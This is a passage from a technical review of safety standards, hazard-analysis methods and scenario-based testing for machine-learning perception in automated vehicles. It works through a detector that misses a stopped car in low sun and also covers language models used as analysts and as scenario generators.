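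The engineers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the network does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. Hawkins found such a limit by adding artificial haze to the images. His chosen network kept its score of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5. The vehicle team could respond by slowing the car in fog or relying on another sensor, but they would first have to convert 0.5, a setting in an image-processing method, into a visibility in metres that the car can measure. The duty to report covers only the limits that somebody has found.

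All of this evidence goes into an assurance argument, which links a claim such as "the detector is safe enough for this car" to the tests, data and analyses that support it. The manufacturer has to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses machine learning in general without going into the details of deep neural networks, so it covers some newer designs poorly. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) applies the specification to large language models in vehicles, using the example of a steering command that arrives too late. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

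### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, addresses the vehicle as a whole. It requires a safety case that covers long lists of topics, and an independent assessment. The lists can be a useful check on a Clause 7 search because someone outside the project wrote them, but the standard sets no pass mark for safety.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, applies only to vehicles at levels 3 and 4, where the system drives under set conditions. A driver must take over on request at level 3 but not at level 4. The document covers design, testing and the period after release, and an annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft in which a "similar amount of real-world test driving" to that for today's driver assistance was considered appropriate for level 3. They calculate test distances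 using the method suggested in ISO 21448 and conclude that the distances for higher levels of automation would be too long to drive. The draft and ISO 21448 therefore imply very different amounts of test driving.

### How other industries treat failure without a fault

The car industry is unusual in dividing hazards between two standards, ISO 26262 for those caused by faults and ISO 21448 for those that arise without a fault. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. The same analysis therefore covers a broken scanner and diagnostic software that misses a tumour while working as designed. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as under ISO 21448. TIR34971, a guidance document from the US medical instrumentation association AAMI, applies this process to machine learning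 and adds causes of hazards such as unrepresentative data.

Makers of protective sensors for industrial machinery faced this problem long before neural networks. A laser scanner that stops a machine when someone steps too close can miss a leg in black trousers even when nothing in the scanner is broken. The IEC 61496 series of standards therefore requires tests with very dark objects and with interfering light. This works well because the scanner has one simple task and engineers know which physical conditions could defeat it. They have no comparable list of conditions for a neural network that must recognise people in camera images, in any posture and clothing. For earth-moving machines, which work in more varied surroundings, ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, still a committee draft, follows the approach used for cars.

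In aviation, regulators set some of the numbers themselves. For large aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers control design errors separately, through development processes that get stricter as the possible consequences get worse. Those processes depend on reviewers tracing requirements into the software, which they cannot do with a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed guidance on "learning assurance". An applicant defines an operational design domain for the trained part itself, shows that the data represent it, and provides evidence that the network will perform on inputs outside its training data. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a common process standard. The engineering work is similar to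 that in ISO/PAS 8800, but an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator before the aircraft can enter service.

The MEM and GAMAB principles come from railway engineering. Under European Union law, a railway can justify a significant technical change by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. There is little accepted practice for learned obstacle detectors on driverless trains, so the railway has to rely on a comparison or an explicit estimate. To compare the detector fairly with a human driver, the railway needs to know how often drivers see obstacles in time to stop.

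ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers guidance for all sectors. It classifies AI functions by what they do and by how well existing safety standards can show that the technology is safe. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and ISO's example is a car component that needs only ISO 26262. Trained perception networks will rarely fall into this class.

### Which documents bind anyone

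ISO standards are voluntary, but a carmaker can contractually require a supplier to follow ISO 21448, and a court may consult the standard when judging whether a manufacturer took enough care.

ISO is also revising both documents. The German standards body DIN gives 14 October 2025 as the start date of the ISO 21448 revision in its project entry *Road vehicles*. According to ISO, the second edition had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026. ISO still describes it as a "general argument framework and guidance", which does not suggest that it plans to add a risk threshold.

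ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in March abandoned a plan to reissue it as a two-part PAS. On 7 October it registered two projects for full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and concepts and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements. Later parts are to cover specific methods such as machine learning. Two supporting reports, begun in June, have the working titles *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Until this work is finished, manufacturers have only the 2022 and 2024 texts to follow.

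On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted two regulations on automated driving, bringing them closer to becoming law. They have the same content, but one falls under a 1958 agreement and the other under a 1998 agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they do not apply to the emergency brake.

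The 1958 version, draft UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but under the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object. Blocking it would take objections from more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement, or at least 13 of the 62 reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. That seems unlikely, since the parties that voted in June were unanimous. Once the regulation is in force, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks.

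The 1998 agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada voted for that version, but manufacturers there have no new obligations until their own governments act. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country can adopt all or part of the text through its national process, or tell the forum why it cannot. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

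Some binding rules already exist. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the approval requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The US rule on emergency braking is also binding, although its main deadline has not yet arrived.

### Whether following the process shows that a car is safe

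ISO sets no numerical limits, so a manufacturer could produce every item of evidence in the table above and still sell a dangerous car. It could choose a lenient acceptance criterion, search for triggers with a weak method, justify a short test programme and write a fluent argument.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more technical criticism of ISO 21448. For automation at level 3 and above, the standard suggests deriving performance figures for components from a risk limit for the whole vehicle, but it barely explains how and only mentions the statistical methods needed. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the missing detail, and in Hawkins's example the permitted number of missed stop signs comes from an analysis he does not show.

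In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI has so many uses, and changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed checklist such as the US braking test, which leaves out low sun. A written argument alone does not satisfy ISO 21448, which also requires test results showing that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion.

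ISO's answer does not explain why the manufacturer should choose both the criterion and the evidence for meeting it. The UN rules remove part of that choice by setting the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulators rely on this review more than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), so the process depends heavily on reviewers' ability to recognise a weak argument. The guidance for judging the evidence was still a draft in mid-2026.

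## Methods for finding triggering conditions before deployment

A manufacturer can deliberately test a car in low sun only after someone has thought of that condition. Most methods for finding such conditions come from older branches of engineering, such as chemical engineering and hardware reliability. They differ mainly in whether analysts start from a set of prompting words, a parts list, a diagram of who controls what, or a record of past errors.

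The stopped car in low sun is a slightly unfair test of these methods, because anyone who applies them now already knows the triggering condition. It still shows at which step a method would reveal low sun as a trigger, and whether that step depends on an analyst happening to think of it.

### Guide words

Engineers in the process industries have used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) since the 1970s. A team divides a plant into parts, lists the properties of each part, such as flow or pressure, and combines each property with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For "more pressure" in a pipe, they write down what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it. The guide words make people consider deviations they would otherwise skip.

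A team can apply HAZOP guide words to a perception component's outputs or inputs. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) applies them to the outputs. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues) applies them to the light, the objects and the camera.

| Guide word | Applied to the output | Applied to the scene and camera |
|---|---|---|
| No | A standing car is missing from the list of objects | A surface reflects no light at all |
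| More | Reflections in a glass building add objects that do not exist | A light source shines more strongly than expected |
| Other than | A pedestrian appears as a static object | A light source gives off a different pattern of light |
| Early or late | The car appears on the list too late for safe braking | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Intermittent, or periodic in time | The car is on the list in some images and not in others | A lamp flickers 50 times a second |

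In an analysis of the output, the low-sun miss falls under the guide word "no". The analysts then have to list possible causes, and the word "no" does not help them think of the sun. The approach is better at revealing kinds of error that a simple count of misses would hide. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the standard guide words because of experience with real malfunctions, and they illustrate it with the Tempe crash, in which the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian.

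Some results are easy to act on. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead gives a negative distance, which is physically impossible, so software can reject it. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

CV-HAZOP is the more direct way to identify low sun as a triggering condition. Zendel and colleagues model computer vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm processes the result. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 properties in total and combined each property with 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to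 Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The published list has since grown to 1,470 entries (Zendel 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*).

The list leads to low sun almost mechanically. The location is the light source, the property is its intensity, the guide word is "more", and the entry gives overexposure of the lit objects as the hazard. The list can also lead to the polished tanker, because another entry describes a reflecting object so close that the system mistakes the mirrored scene for the real one. These entries supply candidates for testing, but neither shows whether a particular detector fails or at what sun angle.

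Zendel and colleagues used the list to check three public collections of test images for stereo vision, in which software works out distances from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to the task. They found 34 of these in the 2006 Middlebury collection, 57 in its 2014 successor and 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, which was recorded on real roads. Most of the hazards they found involved too much or too little light, hidden objects or surfaces without texture. Effects of the air, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together were largely missing.

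The experts then outlined the areas in the images that contained a hazard, and the team ran six stereo programs on the images. The error rate in the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for whole images, and randomly placed boxes of the same size showed no such increase. This is decent evidence that the list identifies real difficulties, although none of the six programs was a trained network. Reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied KITTI's reference distances, so only 37 percent of the pixels in the outlined areas had a reference value, compared with 46 percent in whole images. The measured error rate therefore partly leaves out conditions that disrupt both the system and the reference instrument.

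Zendel, Honauer and colleagues adapted the list in *WildDash* for trained networks that label every pixel of a road image as road, car, person and so on. They could not find enough images to test each hazard separately, and often could not tell which hazard had caused an effect, since blur may come from motion or from poor focus. They therefore merged the entries into ten groups, one of which covers overexposure, glare and halos. The WildDash results page lists three networks that lose 7 to 15 percent of their score in clearly overexposed images. They lose 33 to 39 percent when the windscreen interferes, for example through raindrops or reflections of the interior, which a team that has just investigated a low-sun crash might not test first. These figures are averages over whole images, so a network can lose only a tenth of its score and still miss a car that the vehicle must avoid.

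Narrowing the checklist can also discard much of it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses the checklist to choose image changes for testing vision components, drops the entries that concern the algorithm, and is left with eight changes, such as defocus blur.

Guide words change one property at a time, but a white trailer on a wet road in low sun involves three, and the 884 combinations already form about 390,000 pairs. The words also mostly cover how an image forms, not what the scene means. Varying light, air and lens would not lead an analyst to the rule that a police officer's stop signal still applies after a truck hides the officer. A more basic difficulty is HAZOP's assumption, noted in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), that problems arise only as deviations from the intended design. Deviations are harder to define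 for a trained detector, whose intended behavior is specified mostly through examples, than for a pipe, whose design gives the intended pressure.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a parts list. For each part, engineers record how it can fail, how the failure would affect the whole system, and how to prevent or detect it. The emergency brake would have rows for a cracked lens, a loose connector and a corrupted memory cell. Engineers can easily add a row for "detector reports no object", but the cause column was designed for causes such as wear and broken joints, which have a failure rate per hour. A frozen network does not wear out, and its miss rate depends on the weather and the time of day. An analyst can enter "glare" as a cause, but FMEA does not help them think of it.

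Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, rearranged the analysis sheet so that each row begins with a condition. They analysed the emergency brake of a driverless test robot that detects obstacles with four laser scanners. They took the conditions from a database they built from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. The database divides broad categories, such as weather and illumination, into increasingly specific entries, such as heavy snow. For each condition, experts discuss whether it would affect sensing, the perception algorithms, the decision or the brakes, and what the robot would then do.

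According to the published extract, heavy snow could shorten the scanners' range, and fog could produce false obstacles that trigger the brakes. Heavy rain makes the road slippery and lengthens the stopping distance. By the paper's formula, the robot needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h if it brakes at 5 m/s², and would need about 57 metres if rain reduced its braking to 3 m/s². The perception component works correctly in the rain case, so a team that examined only the detector would not have found the problem.

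Low sun would fit under illumination. The sheet covers only the conditions in the database, and in their first round Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added one condition at a time so that the cause of each hazard would be clear. Suppose that snow cuts the scanners' range to 50 metres. The robot can still stop in time if the road has normal grip, and it can stop on a slippery road if the range is normal. It fails only when both conditions are present, because it then needs 57 metres to stop and has 50. A database of 30 conditions gives 30 single conditions, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, too many for experts to discuss them all.

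In a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted event and work back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. For example, a car hits a standing vehicle if the emergency brake does not act AND the driver does not act. Engineers usually calculate the probability at an AND gate by multiplying the probabilities of the two branches, which is correct only if the branches are independent.

Low sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver. In the earlier invented example, one approach in a hundred had low sun, and the detector missed 10 percent of cars in low sun and 0.11 percent overall. Suppose the driver fails to brake in 20 percent of low-sun approaches and 1 percent of the others, or 1.19 percent overall. The tree multiplies the two overall figures and gives one collision in about 76,000 approaches. The correct calculation treats low-sun approaches separately and gives about one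 in 5,000, about fifteen times as many.

Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a thesis written with the supplier Bosch, lists the independence assumption in fault trees and FMEA's focus on single failures among the reasons classical methods work less well in open traffic. If low sun can cause failures in two branches of a fault tree, engineers can add it as an event that feeds both. But they have to know about low sun first, and nothing in the tree shows that it is missing.

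### Control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen because a part broke or because a controller that worked as built gave the wrong command for the situation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps, applied below to the emergency brake.

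The analysts first define the loss, which here is injury to people, and the hazard, which is that the car closes on a standing vehicle without enough distance to stop. They then draw the control structure. The driver and the emergency brake's software both control the brakes, and the software relies on feedback from the camera by way of the detector and the tracker. Next, they take each command and consider four ways in which it can be unsafe:

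- The software does not command braking although a standing car is in the lane.
- It commands braking on a clear road.
- It commands braking too late, with 20 metres left.
- It stops braking too soon, for example because the detector loses the car halfway through the stop.

The fourth entry is easy to overlook in a test that only checks whether the system detects the car. In the fourth step, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. For the missing command, they trace the low-sun crash back from the empty list to the low scores, the glare and finally the shortage of images with such glare in training.

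Only the last two links mention light or data, and they depend on an analyst's knowledge of cameras. The earlier links follow from the diagram and are enough to show that the software receives the same empty list whether the road is clear or the camera is dazzled. The fifth step turns such findings into requirements, and one obvious requirement is a separate signal for the quality of the view. That would help with glare, fog and a dirty lens, although someone still has to work out how the car can recognise a poor view.

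*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental. It listed 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios, and concluded that STPA is effective and efficient. The counts show that STPA produces many findings, but they don't show how many were new to Continental's engineers or how many the analysis missed. One of the hazards is that the vehicle does not detect a moving obstacle in front. One of the resulting constraints is that the vehicle "must receive correct data all the time", which restates the problem without specifying anything an engineer could build.

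Analyses of trained components easily end up this general. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from five general weaknesses of neural networks, such as lack of generalisation, and rates the resulting hazards by the ISO 26262 method. The safety goal for lack of generalisation is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen situations. That goal is uncontroversial, but it does not identify specific triggering conditions such as low sun.

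STPA's four types of unsafe command are meant to be complete, which is reasonable because a command can hardly go wrong in any other way. But this completeness does not extend to the circumstances in which a command goes wrong. For example, "does not brake when a car is ahead" covers low sun, a polished tanker and every condition that nobody has thought of, without naming any of them. Molloy and McDermid add that STPA has limits where a driver and a system share control, as with the emergency brake, although analysts can extend the models to cope with this.

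### Looking inside the training process

Ordinary STPA describes the car on the road, but the low-sun miss may have been caused earlier, when people collected images. Of the 31 papers on STPA and learning systems that Qi and colleagues surveyed, only two modelled development as well as operation, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component. Their extension, DeepSTPA, models control loops for both stages. It treats developers as controllers and their decisions about data, training and evaluation as control actions that can be unsafe. It also analyses the layers of the network.

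One demonstration of the method uses an emergency brake in which a network chooses the braking action. The network learned by trial and error in simulation, from a reward that the developers designed. One unsafe action is to forget a secondary goal when designing the reward function, which leaves it incomplete. Another is to use a filter in the network that covers too many pixels or moves in steps that are too large, so that it extracts too little information. A detector with that flaw could well miss the faint edge of a pale car against a pale road.

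Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially", but this rests on their own ratings, without counts or outside judges. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and harder. A larger diagram naturally yields more entries. The remedies they derive, such as more varied training data and a better-shaped reward, are standard practice in machine learning, and a developer who followed all of them might still have no images taken at sunset.

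*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the example. It analyses a motorway driving function whose perception, navigation and planning modules are trained together as one model, and the analysis covers every stage from the first collection of scenes to use on the road. One of its 14 representative unsafe actions is choosing training scenes that leave out the strong contrast at tunnel entrances and exits. Low sun causes a similar lighting problem. The paper also traces poor detection of small obstacles, such as lost cargo, to too few examples, careless annotation and a network design that handles small objects badly. It therefore requires a dedicated set of images and annotation rules for such objects, which a team can carry out.

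UniSTPA covers only models with separate internal modules. Some newer models go from camera images to steering and braking in one step and never produce a list of objects, so guide words such as "no object" have no output to apply to. Analysts can still write down unsafe braking commands, but they must trace the causes straight from the command into the network, without the useful intermediate finding about the empty list. They can also still examine the scenes that developers chose for training, whatever the model's internal structure.

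### Bayesian networks

The methods so far rely on people to propose the conditions, but with enough recorded errors, a team can also look for conditions in the data. One way is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. For the emergency brake, arrows might run from time of day to sun height, then to image contrast, then to the detector's misses. Experts usually draw the arrows, and the probabilities come from annotated test data.

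Adee built such a network for a detector that finds vehicles in data from laser scanners. The first version included occlusion, reflection, weather and truncation, which means that part of the vehicle is outside the field of view. Adee divided the area around the car into cells and mapped the probability of a miss in each cell under each condition. A second measure, pointwise mutual information, shows how strongly a condition goes together with misses. It is the logarithm of

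P(miss | condition) / P(miss)

For low sun in the invented example, the ratio is 10 percent divided by 0.11 percent, or about 91. A ratio of 1 would mean low sun made no difference.

Such a ratio does not show that the sun causes the misses, because low sun often coincides with rush hour, when cars hide one another. Suppose that half of the low-sun images show dense traffic but only a tenth of the others do. In ordinary light, the detector misses 1 percent of cars on open roads and 5 percent in dense traffic, and low sun doubles both figures. The overall miss rate is then 6 percent in low sun and 1.4 percent otherwise, so low sun appears to more than quadruple the miss rate. A causal network that includes traffic lets the team compare images with similar traffic and recover the true factor of two, but the result will be wrong if nobody thinks to include it.

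To find the worst combination of conditions, the team searches all combinations for the one with the highest probability of a miss, optionally weighted by how often each combination occurs. The arithmetic is easy, but there is too little data for each combination. Hawkins's stop-sign example had 1,728 combinations and about 52,000 images, or about 30 images per combination if spread evenly. If the detector passed all 30, its true miss rate for that combination could still be as high as 9.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

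Engineers can reduce the data they need by assuming that conditions act independently. If glare alone makes a detector miss 10 percent of cars and a white rear end alone makes it miss 5 percent, the two together should make it miss about 14.5 percent. But a white trailer against a white sky may be nearly invisible to the detector, and a search that assumes independence would then overlook the combination the team is looking for.

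In his thesis, Adee also tries to find triggering conditions that are missing from the diagram. Statistical tests select scenes for closer inspection, and examining those scenes suggests new causes. One illustration shows cars loaded on a trailer, along with errors in the human annotations. Through this procedure, Adee added traffic density to the diagram as a new triggering condition and repeated the analysis. The original diagram had omitted this ordinary condition even though it drew on expert knowledge.

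This approach can find a condition that no analyst had in mind, provided the errors are in the data and someone notices them. If the annotator also missed the pale car in the glare, the detector's empty list counts as correct. Adee names rare events and the availability of annotated data among the work's limits, and argues that complete ignorance always remains possible for vehicles in open traffic.

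### Language models as analysts

Qi and colleagues list an early study from 2023 that used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automated vehicle. The appeal is speed, since CV-HAZOP took nine experts a year, while a current language model can draft an interpretation of all 884 combinations in an afternoon.

A language model would propose low sun because people have written a great deal about it, which also limits the value of the suggestion. CV-HAZOP is public, so a model may well have trained on it, and an entry it reproduces from the list is not an independent discovery. A model given only a description of the car also has no information about a particular detector's weaknesses. With access to recorded misses, it could help with the step in Adee's method where someone looks through scenes and names what they have in common.

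Comparing a model's list of triggering conditions with a list from experts does not fully measure the model's performance. Suppose that experts list 40 conditions and a model lists 50, of which 30 match. The model has found 75 percent of the experts' conditions. Its other 20 may be nonsense, or they may be conditions that the experts missed, which would be the most valuable result of the exercise. A score based on agreement with the experts counts both as errors. Telling them apart still requires testing the 20 on the actual detector, which is the slow part of the work.

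### What each method needs and cannot reach

| Method | What the team needs to start | Causes out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Guide words on the output | A description of what the component reports | The condition behind an error, unless an analyst supplies it |
| CV-HAZOP | A model of light, objects and camera | Rules about what a scene means; several deviations at once |
| FMEA sheet by condition | A catalogue of conditions and experts on each part | Anything outside the catalogue; most combinations |
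| Fault tree | A known unwanted event and probabilities for its causes | Unlisted conditions that affect several branches |
| STPA | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback | Particular conditions within a general cause such as "not detected" |
| DeepSTPA, UniSTPA | The same, plus knowledge of the training process and the network's design | Gaps in the data that no developer suspects |
| Bayesian network | Many annotated errors and a diagram of causes | Conditions absent from the data; errors shared by the annotators |
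| Language model | A written description of the system | Weaknesses peculiar to one trained network |

A team can use STPA or guide words while the car is still being designed, when the resulting requirements can still influence which images people collect. A Bayesian network needs a trained detector and a large test set, and by the time those exist, a missing sensor is expensive to add.

### Whether two teams find the same conditions

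The results of most of these methods depend on the people who use them. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) reports that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says that the results of SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, depend on how creatively analysts apply the guide words. These are experienced users' judgements, not measurements of how much results differ between teams.

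In the CV-HAZOP project, at least three people worked on each location, and the team kept every combination for which any of them could find a meaning. This is a sensible way to build a long list, but it combines people's answers without measuring how much they differed. The list grew from 947 to 1,470 entries, which suggests that the first year's work was incomplete, though some of the additions may be task-specific versions of old entries.

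A manufacturer could estimate how many triggering conditions remain unfound with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 30 conditions, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it has also found 60 percent of all conditions, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. The two lists together contain 36 different conditions, so about four are still missing.

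The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that all conditions are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Some conditions, such as fog, will occur to both teams. If the teams also start from the same annex of ISO 21448, or consult the same language model, the overlap might rise from 18 to 22. The estimated total then falls to about 33, of which the teams have listed 32, and the search looks almost complete only because both teams used the same source. Agreement would be stronger evidence that the search is nearly complete if one team worked from a control diagram and the other from recorded misses.

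## Testing by scenario and the question of coverage

Hazard analysis ends with conditions described in words, such as "low sun on the approach to a standing car". To test a car against such a condition, engineers have to choose the sun's position, the car's speed and what is standing in its lane. They also have to decide how many variations to run, since they usually want to claim that the tests cover the whole operational design domain.

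### From a sentence to a test

Engineers commonly sort the details of a scenario into layers. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses five: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects and their movements, and the environment, including weather and light.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed three levels of detail that most later work has adopted. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value.

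| Level | The low-sun case |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches a standing car on a straight road in low sun |
| Logical | Speed 40 to 80 km/h; sun 0 to 16 degrees above the horizon and up to 25 degrees to the side; road dry or wet |
| Concrete | Speed 72 km/h; sun 6 degrees high and 4 degrees to the left; road dry; the standing car is a silver hatchback |

Only a concrete scenario can be run. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), it becomes a test case when someone adds a pass criterion. Here, the criterion might be that the car stops without touching the one ahead. One logical scenario yields infinitely many concrete ones because a continuous range contains infinitely many values, so engineers have to choose a few.

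### Ten parameters with five values each

Suppose a logical scenario has ten parameters and engineers choose five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per simulated run, a single computer would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, needs far fewer runs. With pairwise coverage, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs with 25 value combinations per pair, or 1,125 in total, and each test covers 45 of them. At least 25 tests are necessary, because each test covers only one of the 25 combinations for any given pair, and in practice about 40 are enough.

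This works well for software bugs that need only one or two settings to appear. But a detector may fail only when a white trailer, a wet road and low sun occur together. Three parameters have 125 combinations, and 40 tests can cover at most 40 of them, so any particular combination has less than a one-in-three chance of being tested. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering pairs or triples of the influential parameters and adding tests at the edges of each range. Covering triples takes at least 125 tests here, and someone must first decide which parameters are influential.

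Pairwise coverage also reveals little about a component that fails only some of the time. If low sun is one of five settings for light, it appears in about eight of the 40 tests. A detector that misses 10 percent of standing cars in low sun would have a 43 percent chance of passing all eight.

Engineers can express coverage as a score, but the score depends on how they define it. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulators that generate driving scenes with a learned model, combines the coverage of single values and the coverage of pairs:

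Cov = α × (single values) + (1 − α) × (pairs)

If a test set covers 90 percent of the single values and 40 percent of the pairs, its coverage score is 80 percent when the weight on single values, α, is 0.8, and 50 percent when α is 0.2. Betschinske and colleagues found several coverage metrics in the literature but no threshold for how much coverage is enough.

### Where scenarios come from

Scenarios taken from recorded traffic have the advantage that they really happened. Engineers can search the recordings for difficult situations or replay the sensor data through new software. Replay avoids simulated images, but the recording does not change with what the software does. If the new software brakes earlier, the images still show the car approaching at its old speed. A different camera or mounting position can also make old recordings unrepresentative.

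Crash reports describe situations that have already hurt someone. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) mention a method that turns crash reports and road diagrams into simulated scenarios, and note that it depends on such records existing. Most reports concern human drivers, who crash for different reasons than those that cause a detector to fail. For example, a report about a driver who fell asleep doesn't help determine whether a detector can recognize a polished tanker.

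Hazard analysis can supply test scenarios before any crash has happened, but according to Hodge and colleagues, only a small portion of the scenarios from STPA will be edge cases.

An adaptive search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. For example, an evolutionary search runs a batch of scenarios, scores each by the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle, then slightly alters the worst ones and runs them again. This can find failures much faster than choosing scenarios at random, provided that the score worsens gradually as the scenarios approach a failure. It can also produce worthless failures, such as a pedestrian who appears half a metre in front of a moving car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore requires that a critical scenario be one the car is capable of handling.

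*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a pipeline that combines several methods. It covers combinations of parameter ranges, draws exact values at random within them, groups the hazardous results, and uses the centre of each group as a test. The centre represents its group well but is probably not the worst case.

Language models can now write scenarios from a text description, and image models can generate the camera's view. But the available roads and objects still limit what conventional simulators can test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* points out that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes will rarely test roundabouts.

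### A language model that writes edge cases

Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, built a loop in which language models write scenarios and simulation results guide the next ones. They tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order in a round arena without hitting obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings with seven laser beams, and a policy learned by trial and error chooses its movements.

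One language model writes layouts of obstacles and tiles, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. The robot then attempts each layout 50 times. If it succeeds 45 times or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise, it must write one that differs from its recent layouts.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from this loop with 512 from each of two random generators. The loop's scenarios led to more failed runs and collisions. In one of the worst, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot collided 144 times in 50 attempts. Yet typical rewards were higher than in the random scenarios, possibly because some revisions made difficult layouts easy.

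The comparison with random layouts is weaker than it looks because the loop usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators varied both numbers. Crowded arenas are harder anyway, so random layouts with ten obstacles and twenty tiles would have been a fairer comparison. An engineer could also have predicted trouble because the robot had trained with five movable obstacles of the smallest size, whereas the test layouts allowed ten, each up to three times as large.

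### Discovering a condition or varying a parameter

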